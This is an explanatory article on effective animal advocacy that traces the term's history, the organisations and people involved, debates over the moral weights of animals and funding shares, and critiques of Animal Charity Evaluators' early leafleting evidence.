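# Effective animal advocacy: effective altruism's approach to helping animals

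## What is effective animal advocacy, and where did the name come from?

Effective animal advocacy (EAA) is the study and practice of finding the most effective ways to help animals. The Sentience Institute, a think tank in this area, gives "effective altruism for animals" as another name for it. Most of the work concerns animals on factory farms, the large industrial operations that produce most meat and eggs in rich countries.

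Some people use the term for a group instead of a field. The *Effective animal advocacy* entry in the wiki on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, uses EAA to mean the people within the movement who work primarily on animal welfare. A researcher who has never met an effective altruist can contribute to the field without belonging to the group, and at least one organisation contributed for a decade before the group existed.

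Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good and acts on the answer. Its members compare charities, careers and causes by how much good an extra dollar or hour would do. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) traces the movement to four overlapping communities that came together between 2008 and 2012. The first formed around the Singularity Institute, which worried about advanced AI, and the discussion forum LessWrong. The second was the charity evaluator GiveWell and its funding partner Good Ventures. The third formed around two organizations started by Oxford philosophers: Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The fourth was Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.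 One of its active members was Brian Tomasik, whose essays on reducing suffering later inspired many animal advocates in EA.

### Forerunners

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer supplied much of the theory. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he attacked speciesism, a bias in favour of one's own species. Singer is a consequentialist, meaning that he judges acts by their results. The communication scholar Garrett Broad, in *Effective animal advocacy* (2018), credits Singer's book and the media skill of Henry Spira, a campaigner against animal testing, with helping to cause a surge of support for animal protection in the 1970s and 1980s.

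Matt Ball, who co-founded the leafleting group Vegan Outreach and ran it for over twenty years, was among the later advocates who asked colleagues to judge their work by its impact rather than its ideology. But in a 2014 interview summarised in the *Timeline of Animal Charity Evaluators*, he said he expected research to play a smaller part in animal advocacy than it should, because he thought few people really care about maximum impact.

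In most years of the late 1990s, activists in Seattle handed out tens of thousands of vegan booklets with "no obvious impact for animals", Che Green recalls in Faunalytics' *25 Years Of Effective Animal Advocacy*. Frustrated, they started ARMedia in 2000 to make better advertisements. They dropped the plan within three months, partly because of the cost but mainly because nobody had studied what persuades people to make animal-friendly choices. Green had just become a research manager at Microsoft and was running surveys and focus groups for a living. The group set out to do the same for animal charities, first as the Humane Research Council and from 2015 as Faunalytics. Green believes it was the first organisation dedicated to EAA, years before anyone used the term.

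### From activism to advocacy

The name "effective animal advocacy" comes from Effective Animal Activism, a project with the same initials that began inside 80,000 Hours in August 2012. The project's executive director, Eitan Fischer, was an intern there.

The immediate reason for the project was demand from readers. According to *Project Launch*, the post that announced it, 80,000 Hours had asked its readers a month earlier what they wanted to know about making a difference, and over half of those who replied pointed out that EA had no evaluation of the best ways to help animals. People killed 60 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after lives of extreme suffering on factory farms, and *Project Launch* argued that persuading people to eat fewer animal products was a very cheap way to spare a lot of them. It added that donors could do hundreds or even thousands of times more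 good by choosing some animal charities over others. It cited a book for the 60 billion figure but gave no source for the multiplier, and critics later disputed much of the early research in this area.

According to Animal Charity Evaluators, as the organisation is now called, Fischer was motivated by the lack of any other animal group offering evidence-based advice focused on total impact. The project promised charity recommendations, career advice, volunteering opportunities and a forum. Its first blog post, *Welcome to Effective Animal Activism*, discussed farmed animals as well as the tens of trillions of fish, birds and other creatures that its writers believed suffer in the wild.

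The project soon had a place in the movement's picture of itself. In July 2013, after a summit that brought the EA organisations together, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the former Singularity Institute, listed four focus areas of effective altruism, roughly in order of size and visibility. They were:

- poverty reduction, including health and education in poor countries;
- "meta" effective altruism, meaning work to spread and improve the movement itself;
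- the far future, above all the prevention of human extinction;
- animal suffering.

Animals came last, and Muehlhauser knew of only one organisation in that area, Effective Animal Activism, which was then recommending The Humane League and Vegan Outreach. Muehlhauser called the people in this area "effective animal altruists". Even the organisation's name was not yet fully familiar, since Muehlhauser listed it as "Effective Animal Altruism" among the groups at the summit.

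That April the project had hired its first employee, Jon Bockman, as executive director. In *EAA*, a post from the same year, Bockman also wrote of "effective animal altruists" and announced that the project would narrow its mission to identifying and promoting the most effective organisations. The community forum and related features would move to a separate website. The project would also merge with Justice for Animals, a charity Bockman had founded. The merger gave the project a legal entity in the United States and let American donors deduct their gifts from tax.

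The organisation says it became Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) in 2013. The change probably came late in the year, because Jeff Kaufman, an early effective altruist, still used the old name on 26 November in the blog post *Multiple Cause-Neutral Charity Evaluators* (2013). It is less clear why the word "activism" fell out of favour. Broad interviewed many of these people a few years later and found that they preferred "advocate" to "activist" and that most of them did not fit the stereotype of an animal rights activist, which may be much of the reason.

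No record shows when the exact phrase "effective animal advocacy" was first used. The earliest uses that can be roughly dated come from Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) in about 2015. ACE introduced an Effective Animal Advocacy Research Library and acknowledged that no academic field of "effective animal advocacy studies" existed. Around the end of that year, it was also publishing a series of posts called Foundational Questions in Effective Animal Advocacy.

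ACE then tried to get academics involved. On 12 and 13 November 2016 it held a Symposium on Multidisciplinary Research in Effective Animal Advocacy at Princeton University. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project, its partners were the university's Center for Human Values and the Princeton Animal Welfare Society. Singer and Bockman gave the opening talks. Broad, a researcher studying the movement, put attendance at several hundred, but the organisers' own count, in Animal Charity Evaluators' *Looking Back at 2016 Prospective Goals*, was just over 160 and is probably more accurate. The old name was still in use in Groff (2016), *Four Takeaways from the Effective Animal Activism Symposium*, which has "Activism" in the title and "Advocacy" in the first sentence.

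Some speakers at Princeton were critics. Jessica Sandler, a director at People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), questioned the focus on factory farming. Groff was more sympathetic but wanted researchers to pay more attention to how social movements grow.

The Sentience Institute followed in June 2017. In its launch post, founders Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese (now Jacy Reese Anthis) described an existing "effective animal advocacy (EAA) field" that lacked foundational evidence. They planned to provide some through randomised trials, reviews of other kinds of advocacy and case studies of movements such as British anti-slavery. Their larger aim was moral circle expansion, or widening the set of beings whose interests people and institutions take into account, and the institute later began researching digital minds as part of that aim. Anthis had come from ACE after working there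 as a volunteer, then chair of the board, then a researcher. In these years the phrase seems to have spread largely through a small number of people who moved between a few organisations.

In late 2018, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) also used the name for a grant program, the Effective Animal Advocacy Fund. The fund supported smaller groups and newer approaches than ACE's charity recommendations could cover, and in its spring 2019 round it paid out about $1.42 million to 49 of 106 applicants. In 2020, less than two years after the launch, ACE renamed the fund Movement Grants, partly because donors confused it with the unrelated Effective Altruism Animal Welfare Fund, and partly because "effective animal advocacy" described everything ACE did. The staff also noted that the initials "EAA" meant little to anyone outside the movement.

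### Who uses the label now

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) still uses the phrase. In September 2025, *Introducing "Better for Animals"* (Salmen and Taylor, 2025) presented ACE's public guide to the research on different tactics, subtitled "Evidence-Based Insights for Effective Animal Advocacy". Green used the phrase the same year to sum up a quarter-century of Faunalytics. The EA Forum has a tag for it, with posts from 2016 to 2025, and the philosopher Jeff Sebo wrote a chapter titled "Effective Animal Advocacy" for a 2020 handbook of animal ethics.

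Coefficient Giving, a leading funder in the area that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, doesn't use the phrase "effective animal advocacy" on its *Farm Animal Welfare* page. It funds campaigns against cages, research into humane farming technology, the growth of advocacy groups in emerging economies and the development of meat substitutes, all of which would count as EAA under the Sentience Institute's definition. So the label is used mostly by researchers, charity evaluators and people already involved in EA, and much of the work is done without it.

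### The people behind it

Broad's study is the fullest outside account of the early advocates. Broad held two 90-minute focus groups in New York with 19 self-identified effective altruists who cared about animals, recruited through online forums and paid a modest sum. Broad then conducted about 25 longer interviews with staff and leaders of the main organisations, researchers and entrepreneurs, and attended meetings and conferences between August 2016 and March 2018. Nearly all the participants lived or worked in the United States. Because of this sample, the study is good evidence of how leading members explained themselves but poor evidence of how common any opinion was. Broad received a grant from ACE's research fund while the paper was under review, and states that the paper was finished before the grant application.

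Some participants had started as animal advocates and found that EA suited the way they already thought, while others had started in EA, where friends persuaded them to take animal suffering seriously. Most reasoned as utilitarians, as Singer does, and chose their diets accordingly. Many were vegan, but some ate a little beef, dairy or shellfish such as mussels while avoiding chicken and eggs, because they believed a diet of poultry and eggs involves many more animals in worse conditions. The Princeton group was mostly young, white and highly educated, with careers in technology, finance, academia and charities. The animal protection side brought in more women than EA usually had.

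They also valued professionalism. Tobias Leenaert, who wrote a book on vegan strategy, told Broad that "professional is the new radical". One focus group member, Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, feared that provocative protest could damage the whole movement, whereas an unsuccessful approach to a company would only waste money.

These advocates had joined a movement with a long-standing disagreement between abolitionists and welfare reformers. Abolitionists, such as the legal theorist Gary Francione, hold that using animals is wrong in itself. Francione wants advocates to work for strict veganism through nonviolent education. Welfare reformers seek changes that improve animals' lives while people are still farming them, such as cage-free housing for hens, though many would also like animal farming to end. The political philosopher Robert Garner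 agrees with the abolitionists that past protection laws achieved little, but thinks that better ones could achieve more.

Broad's participants mostly regarded this argument as a distraction. David Coman-Hidy, president of The Humane League, said that an effective activist feels no need to express a belief and just wants "points on a scoreboard". Bockman wrote in 2015: "Ultimately, I ignore ideology and try to do what's best for animals." Several participants thought of themselves as abolitionists at heart. Witwicki thought reforms were worth pursuing because they had a reasonable chance of bringing the end of animal farming closer.

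Broad replied that the advocates' neutrality is itself "an ideological choice", and so is their comfort with wealthy donors and corporate partners. This neutrality has practical effects, because an organisation with paid staff and good records can satisfy an evaluator more easily than a radical grassroots group can, or a campaign for political change that may take decades. Broad acknowledged that the advocates argued about this among themselves.

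Broad seems right about the moral side of the dispute. Any measure of effectiveness needs a rule for what counts as success, and a rule that counts only suffering prevented already sides with Singer against Francione, who would object to the use of a hen however well she lived. But abolitionists and reformers also disagree about whether reforms lead the public towards ending animal farming or make people comfortable with it. Evidence can bear on that question whatever one's ethics, so the advocates' refusal to commit in advance is easier to defend there.

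Veteran animal advocates also had a complaint, which Ingrid Newkirk, PETA's founder, expressed at a national conference in 2016: "Animals aren't numbers; they are individuals." Within EA, meanwhile, a focus group participant described animal welfare as the "least respected of the most respected" causes. Participants attributed this to speciesism, sincere disagreement over priorities and a belief that animal advocates were emotional and careless with evidence, among other things. They also thought that local EA groups tended to keep their founders' views. Anthis remembers having to fight to get animals onto the programme of the main EA conference in 2015, and says that the hostile parts of the movement later became much more sympathetic.

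## Why do effective altruists rank animals as a cause, and how highly?

Effective altruists compare causes by scale (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how few resources it gets) and tractability (how much extra effort would help). Factory farming rates very high on neglectedness and fairly high on tractability. Its scale is enormous if measured by the number of animals. But comparing numbers of chickens with numbers of people requires deciding how much a chicken's suffering matters, and most of the disagreement within EA is about that.

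Roughly 145 billion animals live on factory farms, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). Most of them are fish and chickens. The *Animal welfare report* by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, counts 23.7 billion chickens alive at any time. About 7.5 billion of those are egg-laying hens, nearly one for every person on Earth. People kill about 100 billion farmed fish, 1.5 billion pigs and 300 million cattle a year.

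80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* gives a much larger total, "trillions of farmed animals", and estimates that 97.5% of them are in factory farms. A total above a trillion has to include shrimp and insects, so even the raw count depends on which animals one thinks matter. A commenter on the EA Forum post *EA is underfunding animal advocacy* cites an estimate by Hannah McKay and Sagar Shah that people kill 1.12 trillion farmed animals a year, more than 900 billion of them shrimp, fly larvae and silkworms.

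Very little charitable money goes to farm animals. Open Philanthropy reported that about 3% of American philanthropy went to animals and only 0.03% to farm animals. It also guessed that a single captive orca, Tilikum, had attracted more advocacy than all the world's farmed fish. The EA Animal Welfare Fund raised $10 million in 2025, a record year for the fund. By comparison, GiveWell directed about $427 million that year, nearly all for global health, based on its *Metrics Report 2025*, which gives $303 million as 71% of the total.

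The record on tractability is mixed. American activists spent years trying to persuade people to become vegetarian or vegan, but according to Open Philanthropy only about 1% of Americans have done so, a share that barely changed in two decades. Pressure on companies has worked better. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's grantees won promises from LDC, France's largest chicken producer, and Edeka, Germany's largest retailer. Coefficient Giving estimates that these promises will affect about 165 million chickens a year if the companies follow through.

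### Comparing a hen with a person

A donor choosing between helping hens and helping children needs a common unit to compare the benefits. Effective altruists usually start with the welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst an animal can feel at a given time, relative to a human's. If a hen's range is a third of a human's, then going from her worst state to her best is a third as big a change as going from worst to best would be for a person.

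A moral weight is how much a unit of one species' welfare counts relative to a unit of another's. If the unit is a share of each animal's welfare range, and a donor thinks equally intense suffering matters equally in any species, the moral weight equals the welfare range. A donor who thinks humans matter more just for being human would discount animals' welfare further.

The most extensive attempt to estimate these ranges comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that received $315,500 from Open Philanthropy for the work in 2021. Because nobody can measure a welfare range directly, the project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, looked for traits that might go with a wide one, such as the ability to learn from rewards. Specialists in philosophy, comparative psychology, entomology and veterinary research searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for about 90 such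 traits, then used several models to turn the results into numbers. The middle estimate for a chicken was about a third of the human range, but the uncertainty was huge, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.87.

The estimates also rest on philosophical assumptions:

- utilitarianism, here meaning that welfare can be added up across individuals;
- hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly;
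- symmetry, meaning that the worst feelings are as bad as the best are good;
- unitarianism, the view that a being's species makes no difference to how much its welfare matters.

Fischer expects dropping hedonism would change the comparison between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on almost any theory. At an EA conference in 2023, he told people who disliked the results to look at their own moral commitments before blaming the estimates.

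### A worked comparison

In 2023 Ariel Simnegar, an effective altruist who did not work on animal welfare professionally, argued in a long EA Forum post that Open Philanthropy was giving far too little to animals. The post quoted a rough 2016 calculation by Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders.

1. Campaigns against caged eggs spared about 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen benefits for two years, a dollar affects 400 hen-years.
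2. Karnofsky guessed that life outside a cage is 25% better. That makes the gain worth 100 hen-years of life per dollar.
3. Multiplying by the hen's moral weight, *w*, converts this into human terms: 100*w* human years per dollar.
4. The Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets and was GiveWell's top charity, could save a year of human life for about $100, or 0.01 years per dollar.

Dividing the third figure by the fourth gives 10,000*w*. If a hen counts as much as a person (*w* = 1), the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. With Rethink Priorities' middle estimate of one third, they do about 3,300 times as much.

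The first input, the 2016 figure, is out of date. Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied to Simnegar that the figure was based on the early success of a few American campaigns and that funders had since funded many of the best opportunities. She thought the next dollar did about a fifth as much good as the average dollar in a later analysis of such campaigns. Applying the same discount to the 2016 figure gives 80 hen-years per dollar. The table shows how many times more good the campaigns do than bed nets under each assumption.

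| Hen's moral weight (human = 1) | 400 hen-years per dollar | 80 hen-years per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1/3 | 3,300 | 670 |
| 1/10 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 20 |
| 1/2,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 | 0.2 |

With the older figure, bed nets beat the campaigns only if a hen's moral weight is below 1/10,000 of a human's. The discount raises that threshold to 1/2,000. Even with the discount, the campaigns do four times as well as bed nets at a weight of 0.002, the bottom of Rethink Priorities' interval.

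At a weight of 1/2,000, a year of a child's life is worth as much as a year outside a cage for 8,000 hens. Many people would accept that trade, or a more lopsided one, without feeling they had made a mistake. The calculation makes the implications of their view explicit, but it can't prove the view wrong. The 25% improvement is also a guess, and if the real improvement were 2.5%, every figure in the table would fall by a factor of ten.

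### Simnegar against Open Philanthropy

Simnegar's own headline figure was about 1,000, from a later analysis that combined Rethink Priorities' weights with newer estimates of what cage-free campaigns achieve. Even if the next dollar were ten times less effective than the average one, Simnegar argued, the ratio would still be 100 to 1 in favor of hens. Yet Open Philanthropy had given animals an average of 17% of its near-term funding, which is money spent on people and animals alive now or soon rather than on the far future. Simnegar wanted that share to rise over several years to nearly a majority.

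Simnegar spent most of the post trying to work out what Open Philanthropy would have to believe to justify the 17%. One possibility is that it thinks pleasure and pain are a tiny part of a good human life, compared with love, knowledge or friendship. But that part would have to be about 0.1% to cancel a thousandfold advantage, which fits badly with how people in severe pain behave. Simnegar cited patients with chronic muscle and joint pain who would accept a one-in-five risk of death for a cure.

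Alternatively, it might value a unit of human welfare a thousand times more than a unit of a hen's. Simnegar thought every justification for this had an awkward counterexample. For instance, infants are not much cleverer than chickens, and nobody would care less about Danes if they learned that Danes descended from a different species of hominid. A mixture of the two views would also work, such as giving pleasure and pain a weight of 1% and valuing human welfare ten times more.

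Simnegar also noted, as a precedent, that Open Philanthropy had put most of its far-future money into reducing AI risk in 2017, 2019 and 2021, although thoughtful people disagreed about whether that risk was real. EA leaders surveyed in 2019 had, on average, wanted most near-term resources to go to animals.

Oehlsen answered that Open Philanthropy's own estimates put the gap between the next animal grant and the next human one "within one order of magnitude, not three". Its estimates were lower because they used lower moral weights, a narrower range between good and bad experiences, and fewer chickens helped per dollar. Open Philanthropy used its own moral weights rather than Rethink Priorities'. They drew partly on work Luke Muehlhauser had done while on its staff, and in 2022 he had described those numbers as "extremely made up".

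She also calculated that, if the thousandfold claim were right, taking a hen out of a cage for 0.85 of a year would be worth a whole year of human life. In the calculation above, with a weight of one third, it takes 12 hen-years to match one human year. So the later analysis must have treated life in a cage as far worse than Karnofsky's 25% implies. That is possible, since a caged hen may spend hundreds of hours in severe pain, but the figure of 1,000 then depends on how one scores extreme pain as well as on the hen's moral weight.

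Oehlsen also replied that Open Philanthropy set a separate standard for grants in each area, had not tried to make the last dollar do equal good in both, and was unsure whether it should. Its approach, which it calls worldview diversification, divides money between several moral outlooks instead of giving it all to the most promising one. Karnofsky had given practical reasons for this, including the fear that a funder devoted entirely to animals would lose its influence over other philanthropists. Simnegar had already answered that concern by arguing that giving animals most of the near-term budget fell far short of devoting everything to them.

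Oehlsen was persuasive about the cost-effectiveness figures, which had plainly worsened since 2016. She was less persuasive in calling a tenfold gap "well within" the margin of error. An estimate that could be ten times too high could also be ten times too low, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour 17% over 50%. The real defence of the 17% was worldview diversification. Open Philanthropy declined to publish its moral weights, so readers couldn't check how much of the disagreement came from those weights.

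### Can anyone trust the weights?

The most technical objection came from Carl Shulman, a researcher who had himself argued for years that insects might have welfare. He thought Rethink Priorities had determined its answer by choosing which animal's value to hold fixed.

The difficulty is known as the two envelopes problem. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a person matters as much as 3 hens or as much as 3,000. If the donor fixes the person's value at 1, the hen is worth either 1/3 or 1/3,000, and the average is about 1/6. If the donor fixes the hen's value at 1, the person is worth either 3 or 3,000, and the average of about 1,500 makes the hen worth 1/1,500 of a person. The donor's beliefs are the same in both cases, but with 80 hen-years per dollar, the first method puts the campaigns about 330 times ahead of bed nets, and the second puts them barely ahead.

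Shulman's own example compared an elephant with a fruit fly. A reward or punishment may adjust millions of times as many computations in the elephant's brain as in the fly's, and moral importance might grow with that number. Someone who fixes the fly's value and gives this idea a 1% chance will conclude that the elephant matters enormously more, while someone who fixes the elephant's value can give the idea a 99% chance and still conclude that the fly matters a good deal. Shulman warned that, by the same reasoning, thermostat-like programs could outweigh insects.

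Fischer replied that the team had considered the problem and still thought the approach worth developing, though he agreed to look at it again. He also doubted that bigger brains must mean stronger feelings. A clever animal might need less intense pain to keep it safe, because it can also use reasoning to avoid danger. Taking all such possibilities into account, he suggested, elephants and fruit flies might differ by a few orders of magnitude but perhaps not by five or six. He wanted to avoid a method in which the most extreme hypothesis determines the result no matter how unlikely it is. Shulman answered that he did not consider his hypothesis unlikely.

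Brain size matters a great deal if Shulman is right. In the comments on *EA is underfunding animal advocacy*, one reader assumed that an animal's welfare is proportional to its number of neurons raised to some power, and considered both 0.5 and 1.5 reasonable. The total welfare at stake for the main farmed animals is about 2.5 times humanity's with a power of 0.5, but less than a thousandth of humanity's with a power of 1.5.

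Neither side has a neutral way of setting the scale, so precise ratios such as 1,000 to 1 deserve little trust. This weakens the case for helping hens less than one might expect. Shulman thought Rethink Priorities had hugely overstated the case for very small animals, but he still preferred spending the next dollar on animal welfare over Open Philanthropy's other near-term grants. He reasoned that animal welfare was more neglected, because Open Philanthropy supplied a large share of the world's money for the most effective farm animal work, while its global health grants were small next to government aid.

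### The largest funder's programme

In September 2015, Karnofsky announced in *Incoming Program Officer* that Lewis Bollard would lead Open Philanthropy's work on animals in industrial agriculture. Bollard had been a litigation fellow and then a policy adviser at the Humane Society of the United States. He was the funder's first full-time employee in the area, according to Coefficient Giving's *Lewis Bollard* page, and he still runs the programme.

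The funder's farm animal grantmaking grew quickly. By August 2019 the funder had recommended over $90 million in farm animal grants, according to *Lessons learned in farm animal welfare* (Bollard, 2019), a talk at an EA conference. By May 2024 it had made more than 400 grants, ranging from $15,000 to train two veterinary researchers to a three-year commitment of $13 million to Anima International, a campaigning group. The funder's cage-free, chicken and fish programmes alone concern about seven billion caged hens, 15 billion meat chickens and over 70 billion farmed fish.

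In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from the year before, and predicts that the AI boom will bring a surge of new philanthropy. Over $400 million of its 2025 grants went to helping people and farm animals combined. *EA is underfunding animal advocacy* puts farm animals' share of all Coefficient Giving's funding at 9%.

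If these figures are consistent with each other, the programme received roughly $90 million in 2025, about as much as in its first four years combined. That would be around a fifth of the combined money for people and farm animals, slightly above the 17% Simnegar complained about. Animals have received more money as the funder has grown, but there is little sign that much of the increase came at the expense of people.

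### What effective altruists say and where the money goes

Animal welfare has risen steadily as a priority in surveys of effective altruists. In 2024, about 1,850 effective altruists rated how much priority each cause should get. AI risk and global health tied for first, followed by biosecurity and then animal welfare, which was among the highest-rated causes for the first time. Twenty-one percent of respondents called animal welfare a top priority, compared with 35% for AI risk and 30% for global health. Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged in effective altruism rated both AI risk and animal welfare higher than other respondents did.

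The survey also asked how EA should divide its resources. On average, respondents would give about 37% to near-term work for humans, 35% to the long-term future and 24% to near-term work for animals. The animal share had hardly changed since the previous survey. In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which covers 2022 and 2023, respondents wanted 18.7% to go to farm animals and 5.1% to wild animals.

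In surveys, EA leaders and members wanted 18% to 24% of spending to go to animals, but the actual share is about 7%, according to *EA is underfunding animal advocacy*, whose author raises money for animal charities. Coefficient Giving accounts for about two-thirds of the money in that comparison, but it can't be the main cause of the shortfall, because the 9% it gives to animals is above the average.

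Readers pointed out that AI risk also gets a smaller share of funding than survey respondents favoured. Global health is the exception, with more than twice the share they wanted. One likely reason is that GiveWell spent over a decade building a following among donors, many of them outside EA. Those donors might never have given to animal charities, so their donations are weak evidence of how the movement ranks animals. Jobs are somewhat better evidence. Among survey respondents working directly on EA causes, 18% worked on animals, 19% on global health and 42% on AI risk, though respondents could name more than one cause.

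The trend in funding is less clear. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* calculated that animal welfare grants fell by 23% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 9% for global health and 13% for long-term risks. But the underlying data left out several funders. Other researchers who included groups such as Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund found that total EA funding rose between 2023 and 2024.

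Longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most, probably explains much of the remaining gap between what people say and what they do. A cage-free campaign helps hens over the next few years or decades, while preventing human extinction or a disastrous outcome from advanced AI could affect everyone who might ever live, a number large enough to outweigh even the billions of animals on farms today. Someone can therefore accept every step of Simnegar's argument and still give to AI safety, because the argument only compares animals with other near-term causes.

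One commenter on *EA is underfunding animal advocacy* suggested that animals are often a longtermist's second favourite cause. Many longtermists would choose helping hens over providing bed nets in a survey, but devote their own donations and careers to work on the long-term future. Shulman did not make moral weights a priority in his own work, partly because he expected the most important decisions that depend on them to come later, when AI has helped to produce a mature science of the mind. Other longtermists favour animal work because they think today's attitudes to animals could shape how future societies treat all kinds of minds.

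## How does the field decide what works, and who disagrees?

Donors who have decided to help farmed animals still have to choose between leaflets, lawsuits, undercover films and campaigns against cages. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) set out to compare these options. It first told donors, in 2013 and 2014, that leaflets and online adverts turned a small share of people vegetarian at very little cost, but the evidence was far too weak to support that claim.

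### Leaflets and adverts

The leaflet figures came from autumn 2012, when The Humane League and another charity, Farm Sanctuary, handed out thousands of leaflets at two large state universities. They went back two to three months later and surveyed students who remembered getting one. About 2% had become vegetarian or given up all meat except fish, according to Faunalytics' *The Powerful Impact Of College Leafleting*.

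Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) recalculated the figure more cautiously. Of 489 respondents, 16 said they had stopped eating red meat, 8 chicken and 5 fish. ACE used the smallest of these, 5, as the number of vegetarians it could "patch together", counting three students who had each given up a different one of the three foods as one vegetarian. Five is about 1% of respondents, with a range of 0.4% to 2.2% to allow for chance. ACE's 2014 leafleting report acknowledged that only one student reported giving up all three.

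The range accounted only for chance in who answered. Students who had changed their diet were probably more likely to remember the leaflet, and some may have told the surveyors what they thought the surveyors wanted to hear. The survey also had no comparison group, so students who would have given up meat that term anyway were counted as persuaded by the leaflet.

The advert figures were even less reliable. In 2011 The Humane League surveyed people who had clicked on a Facebook advert, landed on a video about factory farms, and then either ordered a vegetarian starter kit (60 respondents) or "liked" the page (44). One of the charity's published percentages was impossible, since no whole number of people out of 44 comes to 26%, and ACE guessed that it was a misprint. ACE estimated that 32% of those who ordered the kit (1.5% of viewers) and 29% of those who only liked the page (5.5% of viewers)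 had gone vegetarian. It assumed that no other viewers had changed at all, which put the total at 2.1% of everyone who clicked. At the going rate of 20 cents a click, that came to just under $10 per new vegetarian. In its 2013 report ACE called online adverts its most cost-effective recommendation, though it also described the survey numbers as "very provisional".

Jeff Kaufman had already listed the survey's faults in *Vegetarian Survey Proposal* (2013): a tiny and biased sample, leading questions, and a charity evaluating its own work. Kaufman proposed showing an unrelated page to a random half of the people who clicked, then using follow-up adverts to bring both halves back for a survey. The charity Mercy For Animals ran a similar trial. Its planners wanted at least 3,200 responses, and ideally 16,000, but got about 2,000.

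In *MFA Veg Ads Study* (2016), Kaufman chose a single test before looking at the data. Among people who had seen the video about four months earlier, 8.4% had eaten no meat in the past two days, compared with 6.4% of the others. A gap that large would turn up about 11% of the time even if the video did nothing. Kaufman first published this figure as 5% and corrected it after readers objected. Mercy For Animals and ACE both read the trial as showing basically no effect, but it was too small to provide much evidence either way.

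ACE's own leaflet trial, in autumn 2013, had a comparison group, which got a leaflet about puppy mills. But it could compare only the people who remembered a leaflet, as Kaufman warned in *Upcoming Studies on Veg Advocacy*. Faunalytics' *Leafleting Outreach Study (Fall 2013)* reports that the comparison group was unexpectedly small, that other activists were leafleting some of the same campuses, and that a few students said they had received a leaflet that did not exist. Students given the vegetarian leaflet were more likely to say they had stopped eating red meat or poultry, yet the two groups' total consumption of animal products changed by the same amount. ACE still kept the 1% figure from the earlier study, which had no comparison group. It called the leafleting evidence "among the strongest bodies of evidence" on advocacy methods, which may have been true because the evidence on other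 methods was also weak.

The reassessment came in November 2017, when Greig (2017) pooled six randomised trials for ACE in *Leafleting Intervention Report*. Every trial had flaws serious enough to leave little confidence in its result. The pooled estimates were compatible with no effect on consumption of any animal product. They ranged from roughly 7% less consumption to 16% more for poultry, and from 10% less to 7% more for eggs. Most of the central estimates suggested that leaflets slightly increased consumption. People who got a leaflet were also slightly less likely to be vegetarian, though chance could easily explain this too.

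Leaflets could still have a small benefit. A 3% drop in egg-eating would be too small for these trials to detect, but could be worth having if leaflets were nearly free. However, Greig estimated the full cost of each leaflet at between 16 cents and $1.60, and thought other methods looked better in almost every respect.

### Nathan, Halstead and ACE

The *Timeline of Animal Charity Evaluators* puts the donations ACE influenced at $147,239 in 2014 and $3.57 million in 2016. On 9 December 2016 Harrison Nathan, a persistent outside critic, published a long attack on effective altruists' animal work. He accused ACE of pseudoscience, fabricating figures and ignoring the scientific literature.

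Bockman, then executive director of Animal Charity Evaluators, replied on its blog twelve days later. Bockman conceded that the 2014 report was too positive about leafleting and said that staff had put off updating it for lack of time. But Bockman defended publishing rough numbers, arguing that a reader who thinks an estimate is too generous can see which input to change, which is much harder to do with praise that has no numbers.

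Bockman also had to deal with conflicts of interest. Nick Cooney had founded The Humane League, worked at Mercy For Animals and sat on the board of the Good Food Institute, which promotes meat substitutes. These three groups were ACE's top charities that year. Cooney had also written up the original leafleting survey. Bockman said that ACE had discussed these ties and did not think they had affected its choices.

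Animal Charity Evaluators admitted more the following year, when Nathan returned to the subject. In *Response to a Recent Critique of Our Research*, its staff said they could not clearly remember why they had preferred the other charities' survey to their own trial. The survey was larger, and they had already finished the calculation when their own results came in. They accepted that preferring the survey may have been a mistake, and they could not rule out unconscious bias in how they chose to count vegetarians.

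Nathan was right about the leaflets. The charge of fabrication is much harder to support, because ACE had published its workings, including the computer code, and anyone could find the "patched together" vegetarians in them.

John Halstead, a Founders Pledge researcher whom ACE had invited to consult, made a more damaging criticism in September 2018. Halstead thought the new leafleting report was good, but pointed out that ACE still judged other work by comparing it with leafleting. For instance, ACE had assumed that teaching about animals in schools was about five times as effective as leafleting. Once ACE decided that leaflets did slight harm, its model implied that the lessons did five times as much harm. Halstead's main concern was corporate campaigns. ACE had no adequate research on whether they improved animals' lives, and it relied on the charities' own claims about which victories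 were theirs. Halstead concluded that ACE's research gave donors little reason to believe that its recommended charities helped animals at all.

Toni Adleberg, who had been ACE's research director for about five weeks, replied the same day in *ACE's Response to John Halstead*. Adleberg said ACE would archive its reports on corporate outreach, undercover investigations, humane education and online adverts within a week, but that Halstead had misunderstood how ACE picked charities. Adleberg argued that a cost-effectiveness estimate describes the average dollar spent last year, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. If a charity's director were embezzling, a new donation could be wasted even if the charity's past results were excellent. So ACE also looked at leadership, track record, room for growth and other criteria.

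The distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer Halstead's point. Good leadership is a reason to donate only if the work being led helps animals, and the research on cages was supposed to show that it does.

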